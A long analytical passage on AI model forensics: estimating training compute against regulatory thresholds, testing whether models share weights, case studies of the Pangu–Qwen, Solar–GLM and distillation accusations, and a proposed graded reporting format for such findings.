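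"Almost certainly" requires a probability of at least 95 percent. To justify the phrase for the threshold of 10^25, an estimate must be at least about 3.1 × 10^25 if its standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude, and almost 10^26 if it is 0.6. An analyst who has only test scores can therefore rarely use the phrase unless the estimate is about ten times the threshold.

These percentages ignore the base rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that comparable models centre on about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that two thirds of them are within a factor of 10 of that. An estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 is more likely to be too high than too low, because there are more small models than large ones. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of exceeding 10^25 falls from 82 to 70 percent and the chance of exceeding 10^26 falls from 23 to 8 percent, so the two terms change to "likely" and "very unlikely". With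 a standard deviation of 0.3, the base rate matters much less, and the chances become 95 and 3 percent.

Real base rates will shift as more companies train large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 released models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. An analyst would also need to know how many comparable models stay below each threshold.

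Computation outside the main run, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the reinforcement learning in the earlier example belonged to this model, the total would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and no adjustment for the base rate, the chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP would rise from 7 percent to 13 percent.

Some rules depend on two estimates at once. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose an analyst estimates that the original took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the modification half as much, with independent errors of 0.3 in log10 units for each. The errors combine to about 0.42, so the chance that the modification exceeded one third is only about 66 percent. The analyst could fairly write that the company "likely exceeded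 one third", but not that it "used half".

The hardest case is a developer suspected of understating its training. If it declares 4 trillion tokens for the model with 400 billion parameters, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The analyst cannot check the declaration against a figure computed from it. If an estimate from test scores is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.6, a fair finding, using the invented base rate, would be: "Training likely took more than 10^25 FLOP (about 70 percent). This rests on test scores, and the model would also score this well with less compute if it were unusually efficient."

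That is a good reason to ask for records, which can settle far more than further tests on the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an inspector with the data, code and intermediate weights could repeat short stretches of the training. The inspector could also check whether each version of the weights has an unusually good fit to the data that the developer says it had just processed. These checks can use as little as 1.3 percent of the original compute, although a clever forger might still defeat them. To show that there was no other large training run, a developer would have to account for everything its chips did, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes.

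## Stating a finding about a model's origin

A model's origin affects how much training compute counts towards a legal threshold. It also matters to companies that want credit for their work and to governments that fund domestic models. Analysts have better tools for determining origin than for estimating training compute, because the weights of related models often stay measurably similar. But some accusers have inferred misconduct directly from a similarity score.

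### Four claims and the evidence for each

Accusations about a model's origin often run together four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The two models' weights are similar | Measurements of both models, and the same measurements on pairs known to be unrelated |
| One developer built its model from the other's weights | More similarity than independent training would produce, and dates or records that show which model came first |
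| One developer trained its model on the other's outputs | Records of the queries and of the training data |
| A named organization did this knowingly | Evidence about people, such as account records, internal messages or testimony |

Anyone with two sets of published weights can measure how similar they are and often show that the models are related. Saying that an organization acted knowingly is attribution, which requires evidence from outside the models, just as attributing smuggled uranium required evidence from outside the material.

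Any of these claims can be true without the next. A developer may start from another company's weights without knowing that the company had copied them from a third. Web pages also contain a lot of chatbot text, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model.

### Testing whether two models are independent

Developers normally start training from random weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number. The test uses the fact that reordering these units, along with their weights, does not change the model's outputs. If two developers trained their models separately, unit 17 in one model has no special connection to unit 17 in the other, but the two units will still resemble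 each other if one developer fine-tuned the other's model (trained it further).

The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 99 times.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as similar to the other model as the original is.

If no shuffled version matches the original, the p-value is 1 in 100, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give. A faster test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs line up in the original order. It can produce far smaller p-values without shuffling.

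Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 are related, and the faster version gave a p-value of practically zero for all 69. One of the related models was Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, more than a third of the number used for Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2-70B.

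A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these tests by shuffling its hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test. In many language models, two sets of weights feed the same hidden units. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each set of weights. If the models are related, the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree.

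This version also works on models with different designs. It separated all the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 main processing layers from scratch. It can also compare single parts of models, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A model with many layers retrained at once would be harder to trace than any in the experiment.

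### What a p-value says

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models are independent, not the probability that they are independent. Zhu and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They ran four tests at four stages of training, and one of the 16 p-values was 0.027. An analyst using the common threshold of 0.05 would have called these independent models related based on that result. If the 16 p-values were independent of one another, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one fell below 0.05.

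For the related pairs, Zhu and colleagues report a p-value of 2.2 × 10^-308, which is roughly the smallest number the software can handle. Chance is then no longer a serious explanation, but a mistake still is, because the probability that an analyst loaded the wrong file is vastly higher than 1 in 10^308. A sensible analyst would report that chance cannot explain the similarity and describe how the files were checked.

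A tiny p-value does not show which model came first, or even that one was derived from the other. Six of the 21 models were trained from scratch, so at most 15 of the 69 related pairs can be a model and its immediate parent. The others are more distant relatives, such as two models that different developers fine-tuned from Llama 2.

A high p-value does not clear a developer either. If the analyst used one of the simpler tests, the developer may have evaded it by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues also count two models as independent if one developer distilled the other's model but started from new random weights. An analyst can therefore fairly write "we found no sign that the company reused these weights" but not "the company developed the model independently."

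### Comparing internal activity and outputs

Other methods produce a similarity score, which an analyst can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of unrelated models. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* recommends two such methods, HuRef and REEF. HuRef compares the directions of two models' weight vectors, which change little during fine-tuning. REEF compares the models' internal activity. Zhu and colleagues found ways of altering a model's weights that defeat HuRef but not their own robust test.

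If the suspect model's weights are private, analysts can examine only its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent by comparing the similarity of their outputs with the similarity among unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct.

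The comparison with unrelated models is essential. When Zhu and colleagues measured only the distance between two models' outputs, Code Llama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independent models were.

*Stemma* (2026) describes another test on outputs, for an analyst who has full access to the possible parent model but can only send text to the suspect model. Its authors assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. A company that expects an investigation could detect the test queries and change the answers, so a negative result would be weak evidence that its model did not come from the possible parent.

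### Screening a thousand models

Suppose that 1,000 developers each say they trained a model from scratch, but 10 of them secretly started from the weights of one well-known model. A test that detects 95 percent of derived models and has a false positive rate of 1 percent will flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 derived models and 9.9 of the other 990. Only about 49 percent of flagged models are derived, so accusing every flagged developer would be wrong about half the time. The test is still useful because it narrows the list from 1,000 models to about 19, each with a 49 percent chance of being derived, up from 1 percent.

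False flags are much more common if the analyst does not know which parent to look for. With 50 candidate parents and a false positive rate of 1 percent per comparison, a model derived from none of them has a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. About 390 of the 990 innocent developers would come under suspicion. Analysts should therefore report how many comparisons they made, including those that found no match.

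A test with valid p-values can keep false flags rare. If the analyst flags only p-values below 1 in 100,000, the 49,500 comparisons between candidate parents and models unrelated to them should produce about 0.5 false flags in total. All of Zhu and colleagues' related pairs had p-values far below this threshold, so it would have missed none of them. However, their test gives exact p-values only for models of the same design. The robust test does not guarantee valid p-values. It produced no false flags in 141 unrelated pairs, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2 percent.

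In the benchmark used by Nikolić and colleagues, at least 90 percent of positive results were correct, but that share depends on the benchmark's base rate. If half the cases were derived (a share assumed here for illustration), the reported figures imply a false positive rate of about 5 to 9 percent. At that rate, only 8 to 16 percent of the flags among the 1,000 models would be correct.

### Pangu and Qwen

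On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices, which govern how a model relates tokens to one another. Each matrix occurs once per layer, so the measurements form four curves from the first layer to the last. The researchers rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

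The paper includes cases with a known origin. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-70B has almost the same curves as the original, as do two models that other developers fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B. The curves also stayed similar when Qwen's developers converted a small ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, which is what Huawei had allegedly done. These cases show that the method can recognise related models, but they don't measure how often unrelated models look related.

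Yoon and colleagues give no false positive rate. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and even if none of the other 65 pairs had reached a correlation of 0.927 by chance, the true rate could be as high as 4.5 percent. Two curves may also correlate strongly because both rise steadily from the first layer to the last. The paper's claim that the pattern survives very long training is circular, because it relies on the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu and assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. The longest further training that Zhu and colleagues report was about a seventeenth as long.

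The wording of the accusation changes within the paper. The researchers write in the introduction that Pangu "may have been derived" from Qwen, but in the abstract they report evidence that it "is derived" from Qwen. In the discussion, they write that Pangu's main contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct", although none of their measurements concerns what anyone at Huawei knew.

HonestAGI also had evidence from outside the weights. Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. This shows that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a company can reuse open-source code without using the model's weights. According to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. An insider could know things that can't be learned from the weights, but their claim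 also needs checking.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the matter.

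The measurements would have supported a narrower statement: "The pattern of attention weights in Pangu is unusually similar to that in Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei may have started from Qwen's weights, but we have not established how often unrelated models are this similar."

### Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, made a similar accusation against another Korean company, Upstage. Ko suggested that Upstage had made its Solar Open 100B by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had trained Solar Open 100B on chips from a government project to develop independent Korean models, and an evaluation was due in mid-January.

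Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the signals in each layer. KoreaTechDesk reports a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent, while Sionic AI's later account gives the original figure as 0.99. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it is almost always high when all the numbers are positive and close together. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first changes the similarity to −1, because one list goes up where the other goes down.

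Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded the next day at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. Digital Today reports that he disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Kim called the similarity a "statistical illusion". He also said that the LayerNorm weights were only about 0.0004 percent of the model, according to Asia Business Daily. Their small share is a weak argument on its own, since a tiny trace can be enough to identify a source. The decisive question was whether unrelated models look just as similar.

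Sionic AI then checked this itself. For each pair of models, it took the layer with the highest cosine similarity and calculated the correlation after subtracting the averages.

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
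| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi, a Microsoft model that nobody had accused of coming from GLM, looked as suspicious as Solar when judged by cosine similarity to GLM. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had moved some layers, and found no meaningful correlation.

Sionic AI revised its conclusion to say that LayerNorm weights alone cannot decide whether one model came from another. It could have gone a little further, because fine-tuning had changed over 90 percent of the LayerNorm values in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, yet their correlation with GLM's stayed close to 1. If that is typical, a correlation near zero between Upstage's model and GLM is good evidence that Upstage did not simply fine-tune GLM. But INTELLECT-3 is only one case, and a developer could reset such a small set of weights on purpose. Upstage's logs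 and checkpoints were therefore valuable additional evidence.

The public dispute lasted only days. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that the industry wanted a transparent scientific procedure for checking the models in the government project. Such a procedure would need to include a comparison with known related and unrelated models before anyone makes an accusation, which Ko's first analysis lacked.

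### The distillation accusations

A developer can distil a rival's model without using its weights, so American companies have relied on records of who queried their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked them to the company |
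|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". Its announcement opens with the combined total of over 16 million exchanges. A reader who remembers only that total might not realise that MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of it and DeepSeek for about 1 percent.

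This evidence has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the Pangu evidence. Account records can show who sent the queries, but not what the company did with the answers. Anthropic inferred that the answers were used for training because the queries were highly repetitive and concentrated on skills such as coding and reasoning. The case against MiniMax is the most persuasive. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company only testing a competitor's product might also switch quickly, but would be unlikely to need 13 million exchanges. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic holds the records.

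In April 2026 the White House addressed the issue in a memo to federal agencies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo accused mostly "China-based" actors, but the article's first sentence calls them "China-backed". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported an allegation that China itself was running the campaign. The claim had changed from one about location to one about state support and then to one about state action, and each of these needs its own evidence.

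In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies state without any probability word that these companies extracted "billions of tokens" from American models. They hedge only on the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

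The agencies also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The number of extracted tokens cannot establish that. A hypothetical ten billion extracted tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. But the claim may still be true, because a small amount of well-chosen data can greatly improve a model late in training. Testing this would require comparing models trained with and without the extracted answers.

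The Next Web reports that the agencies also criticised DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for leaving out the data acquired through distillation.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use. These are separate defences. Whether distillation is common matters only if the companies did extract the data, and even then they may have broken the terms of use, as the agencies allege. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company uses its own models.

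*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July 2026, several independent experts pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a developer can do both. But the experts were right to ask for evidence about K3 itself, because Anthropic's February findings concerned earlier queries. A company's past conduct makes a new claim more likely to be true but doesn't prove it.

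Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation as of June 2026. The September advisory recommends detection systems and information sharing between companies. It also suggests that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that each false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and cannot find out why. The screening problem applies here too, because distillers are presumably a tiny share of all customers.

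A finding about MiniMax could keep the queries, their use and their effect apart (the wording is invented, and "very likely" is a placeholder for the company's own judgement):

- Accounts that we link to MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude. We base the link on request metadata and technical infrastructure.
- MiniMax very likely used the answers to train a model. We infer this from the pattern and timing of the queries, and have not seen its training data.
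- We do not know how much the answers improved the model.

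## A reporting format for AI model forensics

An agency would have no standard format for publishing a finding like the one about MiniMax. Government institutes that test AI models already report some kinds of uncertainty well, but they mostly measure what a model can do rather than how its developer made it.

### How AI institutes report uncertainty now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests American and Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) opens with the finding that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was "probably" the most capable model with published weights when it was released, but gives no percentage for "probably". The layout is more helpful because it separates CAISI's overall judgement, its own test results and the developer's claims. Readers can see that Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models, while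 CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude model on a private software test.

In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) gave 95 percent intervals for the models' overall scores, but none for the headline finding that DeepSeek was "about 8 months" behind the leading models. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance. This matters because the gap was only about two months on the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report.

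The best example so far is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. They labelled it preliminary, dated it, and explained that Kimi K3's interval was wider than other models' because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and they noted that the network had no active defenders. They could have added that one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

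Official guidance covers measurement better than interpretation. In a draft, the US standards agency NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, ExecutiveGov reports. These practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. NIST warns in its *New Report* that common ways of reporting test results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. UK AISI offers a tool that keeps testing a model where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. But NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results.

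The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is meant to help policymakers who must act before the evidence is complete, and it lists evidence gaps in each section. Its summary is less precise about probability. It describes as "plausible" that AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but does not indicate which is most likely. Climate scientists have a more developed system. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes the IPCC's five confidence levels, which depend on the evidence and how far experts agree, and cites an analysis that found they were widely used across IPCC reports.

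Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern the checks themselves. For instance, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe how an inspector could test a developer's training records against its weights. The parties to a treaty would still have to agree on how large a mismatch counts as a violation. The European Commission already uses a 30 percent margin as a standard of accuracy, but only for companies' estimates of their own compute.

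### Ten parts of a report

The format below is a proposal for AI model forensics, assembled from practices that exist separately.

| Part | Contents | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact claim to test, with any legal definition | CAISI's statements of scope |
| Measurements | What the analysts measured and what they took from others | CAISI's separation of its own results from the developer's |
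| Finding | A probability word and a percentage in one sentence | Barnes's Canadian intelligence unit |
| Confidence | A level, with its reasons | British intelligence assessments |
| Alternatives | Other credible explanations, with probabilities where possible | IAEA guidance, without the probabilities |
| Detection limits | What the method could have missed | The CTBTO's 500-tonne figure |
| Not covered | Intent, knowledge and responsibility | The US division between laboratories and attribution |
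| Dissent | Who disagrees, about what, and their own estimate | The 2007 estimate on Iran, in part |
| What would change the finding | Specific records or tests | British intelligence assessments |
| Date and stage | Preliminary or final, and when to expect more | Nuclear laboratories' staged reports |

The question needs careful wording. "Did the company copy the model?" combines similarity, reuse of weights, training on outputs and intent. Analysts can answer a narrower question, such as "Did the company start from another model's weights?"

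The format should put confidence and probability on separate lines, as in intelligence reports. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) draws the same distinction for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy.

The list of alternative explanations should include innocent ones. For example, if an analyst finds traces of a rival's outputs in a model, the model's developer may have obtained synthetic training data containing them from someone else, without querying the rival's model. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that developers now commonly use distillation to create such data.

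When a report does not state who was responsible, readers will draw their own conclusions. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the US agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* presented this awareness as tacit encouragement, and the companies' development strategy as part of China's industrial policy. Anthropic had been more explicit in February, when it said it had no evidence of direct involvement by the Chinese government, according to Fox News. However, stating a limit explicitly does not always prevent readers from going beyond it. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 did not address how Moonshot had trained the model, but the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that distillation "may explain why" it trailed.

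Recording dissent in a report is useful only if the dissent is specific. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's members, and the panel warns that members do not necessarily endorse every point. A reader cannot tell from this warning which points someone disputed. A forensic report should name the disputed step and give the dissenter's own numerical estimate.

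### A sample report

In this invented case, Company A has published the weights of a model called Tern-2 and says it trained the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. Tern-2 has 100 billion active parameters, so that training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold. Company B had published a model of the same size, Plover-1, five months earlier.

| Part | Text of the report |
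|---|---|
| Question | Did Company A start from another model's weights? Did Tern-2's training take more than 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules? |
| Measurements | We counted Tern-2's parameters and compared its weights with those of 40 public models. The token counts and chip hours come from the two companies. |
| Finding on origin | Tern-2 and Plover-1 almost certainly share an origin (about 99 percent). Company A very likely started from Plover-1 (about 90 percent). |
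| Finding on compute | Training likely took more than 10^25 FLOP (60 to 70 percent). |
| Confidence | High for the shared origin: chance cannot explain the match, and a second team repeated the test with newly downloaded files. Low for compute: we cannot check the companies' figures. |
| Alternatives | Both companies may have started from an unpublished model, or Company B from an early version of Tern-2 (together about 9 percent). Company A may have counted Plover-1's 12 trillion tokens in its own 15 trillion. |
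| Detection limits | We could have missed a parent model outside our 40, or one that Company A had retrained heavily. We did not test for distillation. |
| Not covered | We do not know who chose the starting weights, whether Company A's managers knew, or whether Company B had given permission. |
| Dissent | One of our four analysts thinks the 15 trillion tokens probably include Plover-1's, because the weights are still so similar. She puts the chance that training exceeded 10^25 FLOP at 50 percent. |
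| What would change this | Training logs and early copies of the weights. If they show that Company A began with random weights, we will withdraw the finding that it started from Plover-1. If they show only 3 trillion additional tokens, the best estimate of compute falls to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. |
| Date and stage | 2 November 2026. Preliminary. We will update it by 30 November, after Company A has had a chance to reply. |

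The two findings belong in one report because the Commission counts the computation behind any weights that a developer reuses. Plover-1 took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Company A trained it on 15 trillion further tokens, the total is 1.62 × 10^25. If the 15 trillion tokens include Plover-1's, or if the models are unrelated, the total is 9 × 10^24. With a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 76 percent for the higher total and 44 percent for the lower. The analysts give the higher total a probability of 75 percent, partly because Company A's chip hours fit 15 trillion tokens better than 3 trillion, so the weighted average is 68 percent. Adjusting for the same invented base rate as in the earlier compute examples lowers it to 62 percent. The dissenting analyst gives the higher total a probability of only 20 percent, so her weighted average is 50 percent before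 any such adjustment.

A press office might turn the report into either of these statements:

- **Overstated:** "Forensic analysis confirms that Company A stole Plover-1 and broke the law by secretly exceeding the EU's compute limit."
- **Too hedged:** "Tern-2 has some similarities to other models. Depending on the assumptions, its training may or may not have exceeded relevant thresholds. More research is needed."

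"Stole" assumes that Company B had not given permission, "secretly" assumes intent, and "confirms" leaves out the roughly one-in-three chance that the model is below the threshold. The AI Act also does not prohibit crossing the threshold, although failing to notify the Commission would be an offence. The hedged version contains no errors, but an official could have written it before anyone examined the weights. It also omits the strongest result, the shared origin.

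### Who should sign each part

The regulator should sign the question before the analysts see any results, for the same reason that CAISI fixes its tests in advance. The analysts should sign the measurements, findings and detection limits. A reviewer from another institution should sign the list of alternative explanations, because people who have spent weeks on one explanation are poor at coming up with different ones. If a government wants to say who was responsible, a separate group with access to witnesses, account records and intelligence should write and sign that statement. The official who decides what to do should sign only the decision.

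The analysts should also approve any sentence in a press release that describes their findings. In NIST's announcement of a CAISI evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Elsewhere, the announcement said more cautiously that the models' shortcomings "may pose" a risk. Lutnick is entitled to his policy view, but test scores cannot establish it. He also had an interest in the result, because his department both tests Chinese models and promotes American ones.

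Companies have a similar conflict of interest when they accuse competitors. Anthropic can report what its account records contain, but an independent group should examine those records before a government relies on Anthropic's interpretation.

### Which finding justifies which step

A regulator can act on a fairly low probability if being wrong does little harm. Let *h* be the harm of taking a step against an innocent developer, and *b* the benefit of taking it against one that did what the analysts suspect. The step is worthwhile if the probability exceeds *h* / (*h* + *b*). The ratios in this table are illustrative, and a regulator would have to choose its own.

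| Step | *h* : *b* | Minimum probability | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the developer | 1 : 19 | 5% | A specific question |
| Request for records | 1 : 4 | 20% | A statement of alternatives and detection limits |
| Inspection | 1 : 1 | 50% | Missing, inconsistent or implausible records |
| Public accusation | 19 : 1 | 95% for the whole accusation | Evidence from outside the model, a second team's check and the developer's reply |

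Where a legal standard of proof applies, such as when the Commission imposes a fine, it overrides these figures. A regulator could also inspect a few developers at random, which requires no suspicion and reduces the stigma of being inspected.

The 60 to 70 percent probability for Company A is above the minimum for an inspection, but the regulator should first request the company's records, because nobody has yet asked for them and they could settle the matter with less effort than an inspection. The regulator could already publish the finding that the two models almost certainly share an origin, but could not accuse Company A of knowingly misusing Plover-1, because the analysts have no evidence about what the company knew or was permitted to do.

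American officials have been much quicker to accuse. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the United States was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Asia Times. A watermark could be good evidence that outputs from American models reached a model's training data, but it would not show who had collected them. In his quoted remarks, Bessent did not give the test's false positive rate.

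An article in Just Security proposes a phased escalation of US legal responses to distillation. This fits a graded approach if each phase has its own evidence requirement. A wrong accusation can also harm far more than one company. Chen and Li report that China's commerce ministry has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies over distillation.

### Objections to graded reports

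**Officials need a yes or a no.** A minister has to decide whether to request records, and an estimate of "60 to 70 percent" doesn't settle that. A table listing the minimum probability for each step solves most of this problem, because comparing the analysts' estimate with the minimum gives a yes or no for that step.

However, the table gives analysts a new reason to inflate their estimates. An analyst who wants an inspection and knows that it requires 50 percent may raise an estimate from 48 to 52. Regulators should look for estimates that cluster just above a minimum. The table also doesn't help much in an emergency, when there may be no time for the milder steps.

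Numbers look more exact than they are, and the usual remedy is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests replacing a statement such as "a 40 percent chance" with "between 25 and 50 percent". This range means that the assessor considers the event at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss. The paper also recommends that assessors describe how strong the knowledge behind the range is.

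This helps, but the ends of a range are judgements too. In the sample report, the dissenting analyst's 50 percent falls outside the majority's range of 60 to 70. Quoting the range without the dissent makes the analysts look more united than they are, while widening it to 50 to 70 percent would hide that three analysts agree. It is better to include the dissent in both the summary and the full report.

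**A violator can use published doubt in its defense.** Company A's lawyers would quote the 30 to 40 percent chance that it stayed below the threshold, much as China's ambassador used the CTBTO's non-detection. A regulator can limit the damage by announcing the next step with the finding: "Training likely took more than 10^25 FLOP (60 to 70 percent). We have asked Company A for the records that would settle this."

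A refusal would then be evidence that a company is over the threshold, but its strength depends on how often companies below the threshold would also refuse. Suppose that 60 percent of companies over the threshold would refuse, but only 10 percent of those below it. A refusal then raises the probability that a company is over the threshold from 65 percent to 92 percent. If 40 percent of the companies below the threshold would also refuse, to protect trade secrets, the probability rises only to 74 percent. A regulator that wants refusals to be strong evidence should therefore offer companies a confidential way to show the records.

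Leaving out the doubt would not stop an accused company from objecting either. China's commerce ministry flatly denied the unexplained accusation about Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Specific evidence is harder to dismiss with a general denial. The objection is stronger for detection limits, since a developer who knows exactly how much retraining defeats a test can retrain a model by that amount. Analysts should publish the general limit and keep such details in a confidential annex.

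Methods for assessing compute lack the reference sets and exercises that would justify high confidence, so analysts should not claim high confidence in a compute finding without reliable records. Tests for shared weights have better support, although Zhu and colleagues ran their trials themselves, on models with a public history.

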